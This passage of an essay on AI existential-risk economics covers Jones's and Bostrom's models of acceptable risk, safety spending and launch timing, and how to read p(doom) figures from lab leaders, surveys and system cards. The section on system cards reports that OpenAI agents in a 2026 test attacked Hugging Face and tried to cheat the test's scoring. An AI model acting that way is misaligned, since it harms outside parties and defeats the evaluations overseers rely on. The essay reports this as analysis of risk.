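δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI).

Without AI, he assumes, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The cut-offs are:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
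|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because utility has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, an American's utility is 6 today and can't go above 7, however rich she becomes. That ceiling doesn't limit the gain from living longer. A person who accepts a lower chance of survival now for a better chance later is trading survival for survival, so the cut-offs in the last column are much higher.

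At γ = 2, giving future generations much more weight lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the cut-off to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

For a society with γ = 2 and no hope of longer lives, the head's 10% is too high and her 4% is just acceptable. Jones's model can't show whether the delay is worthwhile, though, because it only compares using AI with not using it. Jones says that waiting for the risk to fall may be best. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses for safety work. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause. With the error corrected, pausing is best in some cases where the original results had not favored it.

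### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks what society should pay to make it safer. If s is the share of national income that goes on safety, his rule is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of a life is measured in years of consumption. Multiplying cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of a life gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

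Jones's main case assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend in his model is 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was small or the spending ineffective.

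These recommendations look too high, even on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. At his value of $10 million per life, cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The equation appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year. If so, spending 15.8% a year would be the right response to a risk of 10%, the head's figure for release, and a risk of 1% would justify much less.

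### When to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lets the decider choose when to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die of something. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

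(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The cut-off is so high because 1,400 is so large. If superintelligence only extended the 40 years to 60, the same formula would give 33%.

Even if launching now is better than never launching, launching next year may be better still. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people die in the meantime, about 2.5% of them a year if the average person has 40 years left. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20% risk, and each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table shows the chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the launch.

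| Years of waiting | Work removes 5% of the risk a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **80.0%** | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 87.8% | **95.6%** |
| 2 | 77.9% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 76.8% | **90.4%** | 92.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

The best time to launch is immediately if safety work is slow, after a year if it is very fast, and after three years if its speed is in between. Bostrom's fuller model has the same pattern, and most of its optimal waits are under ten years. In that model, never launching is best if the starting risk is extreme and safety hardly improves.

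The waits get longer if people care less about each additional year of life, as most do. They also get longer if people care less about the distant future, unless life after the launch would be so much better that they are impatient for it to begin.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing, or in his words "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers can test the system during the pause, but the tests are useful only if they are willing to act on the results, so they need a rule for responding to them and not just a date. In his model, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, and a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. By Bayes' rule, a single pass lowers the average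 to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses in a model where safety knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable. Pausing later leaves earlier AI systems less well protected, and the pause itself is more dangerous because more powerful systems already exist. A late pause is better only when stronger systems make safety research more productive and knowledge from an early pause would have faded.

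Other dangers also continue during a delay. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a safe superintelligence might prevent some of them, such as engineered pandemics, so postponing superintelligence tends to lower the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others.

### Whose loss, and who values it?

The 6% threshold depends on whose losses the head includes in L. Suppose her company is worth $100 billion and a delay would cost it $8 billion. If she counts only what shareholders can lose, the threshold is $6 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay, so she should release the model. But if a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of death by six percentage points is worth $600,000 to each American, and the benefit to just 14,000 of them would exceed the cost of the delay. Jones concludes that AI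 laboratories impose "huge externalities" on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

Insurance can make this worse. In a passage that Healthcare Economist quotes, Ehrlich and Becker warn that insurance usually discourages self-protection when the insurer can't see how careful the customer is. A laboratory that expects the government to pay for any disaster is in much the same position as that customer.

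A decision-maker who would die in a catastrophe may still accept more risk of it than is good for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept a higher risk, even if they value their own survival.

Adding everyone's interests together doesn't settle who should bear the risk. Bostrom acknowledges that old, ill or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people. His averages also hide the danger, since life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140 even with a 90% chance that everyone dies at once. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter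 on the LessWrong version objected that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding which launch date is best overall.

The value of the loss is equally disputable. The $600,000 for a six-point cut in risk is about seven years of American national income per person, which nobody could pay. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and admits that many people would disagree. Counting future generations could make L large enough to justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments can't use an argument that demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit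 analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do.

Finally, the head's six points may be wrong. Experts have made large errors even about devices they designed themselves. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, a 1954 American bomb test that yielded 15 megatons when the bomb's designers had expected 6.

An error matters more when the decision is close. In the head's second set of utilities, delaying loses 5 units and a catastrophe would destroy 1,010, so she is right to delay even if doing so reduces the risk by only a tenth as much as she thinks. If delaying instead lost 5% of what was at stake, overestimating the reduction by two percentage points would be enough to make it the wrong choice.

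## Reading figures given by people who help decide the outcome

The laboratory head knows what she meant by her 10% and her 4%. Newspaper readers usually get a single percentage from someone in her position, often in a reporter's paraphrase. They can still learn a good deal from it by asking:

1. Which event does the figure cover, and by when?
2. What does it assume governments and other companies will do?
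3. Does it average over the speaker's own future choices, or take one course for granted?
4. If the figure comes with an "if", is it the risk on learning that the condition came true (evidential) or the risk if someone made it come true (interventional)?
5. Is the speaker making a forecast, giving a warning, pleading for something or justifying a decision?

The event and the period that a figure refers to change easily in the retelling, so it helps to check both against the original wording. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the survivors die too. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" and soon afterwards gives it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. At a constant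 yearly risk, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% over four years is about 2.6%.

It is harder to tell what a figure is for. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists small talk, attention and reputation among the reasons people make predictions, and someone with power over the outcome has further reasons. A warning that works will look like a bad forecast afterwards, because people will have acted on it. It also isn't obvious which way to correct for a speaker's motives. Axios reported that some people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. But Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*

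### Amodei's 25%

At a conference in September 2025, Amodei said, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", and he gave no date. Those figures leave no probability for a merely disappointing future, so he probably wasn't dividing up carefully defined outcomes. The interviewer had asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took Amodei to include badly misused AI and other threats to society.

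In an interview with Fortune (2023), he had put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". We can't conclude that his estimate rose, since going wrong and going really, really badly may not be the same event. He was already pairing his estimate with a call to act, adding that it was "incumbent on us" to do something about the risk.

Neither statement specifies what Anthropic or anyone else would do. Amodei later said both were unconditional, so they average over his company's choices too. As with the minister's two advisers, very different opinions could produce the same 25%. One person might think the risk is 5% on the right path and 45% on the wrong one, and that the two paths are equally likely. Another might put the risks at 1% and 33% but think humanity has only a one-in-four chance of taking the right path. Both arrive at 25%, though the second person thinks the technology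 is less risky on either path and has less confidence that people in Amodei's position will choose the right one.

Since then Amodei has said that intervening could lower the risk, but not by how much. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his January warning of a "real danger" unless people intervene, which describes the risk if nobody does. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his September claim that slowing down could "greatly reduce the risk". That claim describes the effect of an intervention, but readers can't tell whether "greatly" means by a third or by nine-tenths.

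### Musk, Altman and Hinton

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has put his p(doom) "as high as 20%", in Axios' words. This is the upper end of a range, with no event or date specified. After releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This is close to what Hieronymi calls the fatalistic attitude, which makes sense for a genetic condition but not for something one's own company is building. In September 2026 Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, so he presumably thinks the outcome depends on what companies do.

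Sam Altman has avoided percentages. In October 2025 he said only that the risk was big enough to take seriously. A year later he pledged to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, writing "we will do the same" in a post that Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes. The pledge announces a decision about his own company, and outsiders can check whether he carries it out, which they can't do with a p(doom).

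Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, came closer to a usable statement. Axios quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", after which "most people could die". He states a condition, and as a member of the board's safety committee he has a say in whether OpenAI meets it. But he doesn't explain how robust alignment would need to be, and his "we" could mean OpenAI or humanity.

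Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and makes none of these decisions. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Hubinger's 10% was already in the news that week, so Hinton may have been agreeing with that figure more than giving his own. His older figure of 10–20% also partly reflected other experts' views. He said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, and that he lowered it because they thought the risk was smaller.

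As an outsider, Hinton can average over what the laboratories might do without having to predict his own choices. But he doesn't say what he expects them to do, so readers can't tell whether his 10% already allows for the caution he recommends.

### The AI Impacts question

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its best-known question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints, researchers are asked to estimate the probability that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question doesn't specify a date or which policies to assume.

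The median answer in the latest round of the AI Impacts survey was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. The median had been 5% a year earlier. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. Few respondents can have much say over what a laboratory releases, so it is reasonable to read their answers as outsiders' forecasts.

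Each respondent had to choose a baseline. Some may have assumed strict regulation and others none, and the median combines their answers. Question wording also affects this group's answers. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

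*Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that an audience at Harvard was asked nearly the same extinction question as the researchers surveyed in 2023, but with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The added word may have led people to leave out any efforts to prevent a catastrophe. But the audience had chosen to attend the event, and the surveys were more than two years apart, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the wording.

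In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI summarises the survey's median as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so a respondent's figure for everyone dying could be lower than 10%. Some respondents may also have expected governments to stop development in time, and their figure for "if we keep building it" would then be higher. The published median is not enough to calculate the probability Scher describes.

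*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoided this problem by stating the policy each estimate assumed. In it, 272 experts rated 24 risks in two scenarios. Under business as usual, they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they judged only five that likely. These catastrophes are far smaller than extinction, but a minister can see roughly how much the experts thought mitigation would achieve.

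Hubinger, Hinton and the median researcher all give figures around 10%, but these figures don't necessarily confirm each other. They cover different events and periods, and people who have read one figure may repeat it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models also gave a median of 10% when researchers asked them the AI Impacts question, and warns that the models are probably repeating published polls.

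### Ratings in system cards

Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that Hubinger also said the risk from today's models is low. His 10% estimate concerns much more capable systems over the next ten years, so the two claims are consistent. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

An AI company's official ratings usually appear in a system card, the report it publishes with a new model. They cover only that model and generally assume that the company's safeguards are in place. The baseline policy is therefore one that the company itself sets and can change.

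Suppose the laboratory head's system card puts the risk of a serious accident in the model's first year at 0.1% with safeguards, and she privately thinks it would be 5% without them. If there is a 10% chance that the safeguards fail, or that she removes them because customers complain, the risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

nearly six times the published rating. To compare two companies' ratings, readers need the risk without safeguards as well, and some evidence of how well the safeguards work.

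A rating for a released product also leaves out what can happen before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, investigators found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to cheat it. Safeguards on the product that customers use would not have prevented the attack.

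### A forecast and a plan by the same authors

The AI Futures Project has published both a forecast, *AI 2027*, and a recommendation, *AI 2040*. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, described how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years, with two endings that depended on whether the leading company slowed down. *AI 2040* recommends a policy called Plan A.

Kokotajlo's p(doom) in April 2025 was 70–80%. His figure for total catastrophe under Plan A is about 15%. A reader who took both for forecasts would think that he had become far more optimistic. Suppose instead that he still holds the 70%, that both figures concern the same event, and that Plan A is 20% likely, the top of the authors' range. His risk without the plan is then

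(70% − 0.2 × 15%) / 0.8 = 84%.

On these assumptions he is as worried as before, and the gap between 84% and 15% is why he recommends the plan.

The 15% is the risk if governments adopt Plan A. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, complained that the assumption of good American decisions is "so fantastic, that small problems don't matter". That would be a serious objection to a forecast, and it is a good reason to think Plan A unlikely, but it doesn't affect the 15%.

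### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at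 12% or more.

Good forecasters can often point to their record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record wouldn't expose someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. We would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure of telling them apart by the Brier score.

That number is so large because the two are forecasting different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they forecast the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, or about a thousand if all the events had true probabilities below 1%. Nobody has a thousand events comparable to an AI catastrophe either, but forecasters can build up a record on smaller harms. Harford describes one such project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses of at least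 a thousand lives or a billion pounds. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that skill at forecasting small accidents carries over to extinction, and for now nobody can show that it does.

The usual reply to them is that a government that refuses to use a number still acts on a hidden one. In the earlier example, a ministry could spend 2 units on inspections to help prevent an accident that costs 500. If it declines because nobody knows the risk, it acts as though inspections would reduce the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points. Citizens can challenge that figure only if someone states it.

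I find this a convincing argument for making estimates, but it doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's other demand. They say that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "10%" isn't one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly calls for examining the "actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" behind the figures. If an official says what kind of fault inspections would find, and how often, opponents can check that claim even if his final percentage is a guess.

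Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help "companies and other private decision makers". This exception is odd for AI laboratories, because if a laboratory releases a dangerous model, everyone bears the risk, and most people have no vote on its board. A laboratory head should therefore explain her figures at least as fully as a minister should.

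### What a leader who continues owes the public

Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing just before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The passengers would want to know why Boeing was still building those aircraft.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimates the chance of human extinction as at least 10% and calls that absurdly high. SMARTmania reports that he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and that he would leave if he didn't believe this. He is comparing the probability of extinction if he stays with the probability if he leaves. The head of a laboratory can't give the same reason as easily, because her company also makes AI more capable. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He says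 that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

Leaders often reply that someone less careful would take their place. This is also a claim about conditional figures, so an overall 10% or 25% neither supports nor refutes it. To make the argument properly, the laboratory head has to publish a figure for each thing her company could do, including a third option, to stop building such models for good.

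| What her company does | Risk of catastrophe within ten years | What she assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model now | 10% | A 40% chance of a testing law |
| Delays it for more safety work | 4% | The same, and that rivals don't speed up |
| Stops for good | 7% | The same chance of a law, and that many of her engineers join a less careful rival |

On these figures, stopping is riskier than delaying, so she has a reason to stay in business. But releasing the model now is riskier than stopping, so she has no such reason to do that. A head who says only "if we stop, others will continue" can make the case for delaying sound like a case for releasing now.

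A laboratory head should also say in advance what would change her mind, such as the test result or estimated risk at which she would stop. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who doubts that superintelligence is coming made a similar commitment, promising to support international agreements if, for instance, AI raised annual economic growth above 10% or put more than 20% of workers out of a job. The laboratory head could still break her word, as companies have done by dropping pledges to pause, but others would know she had.
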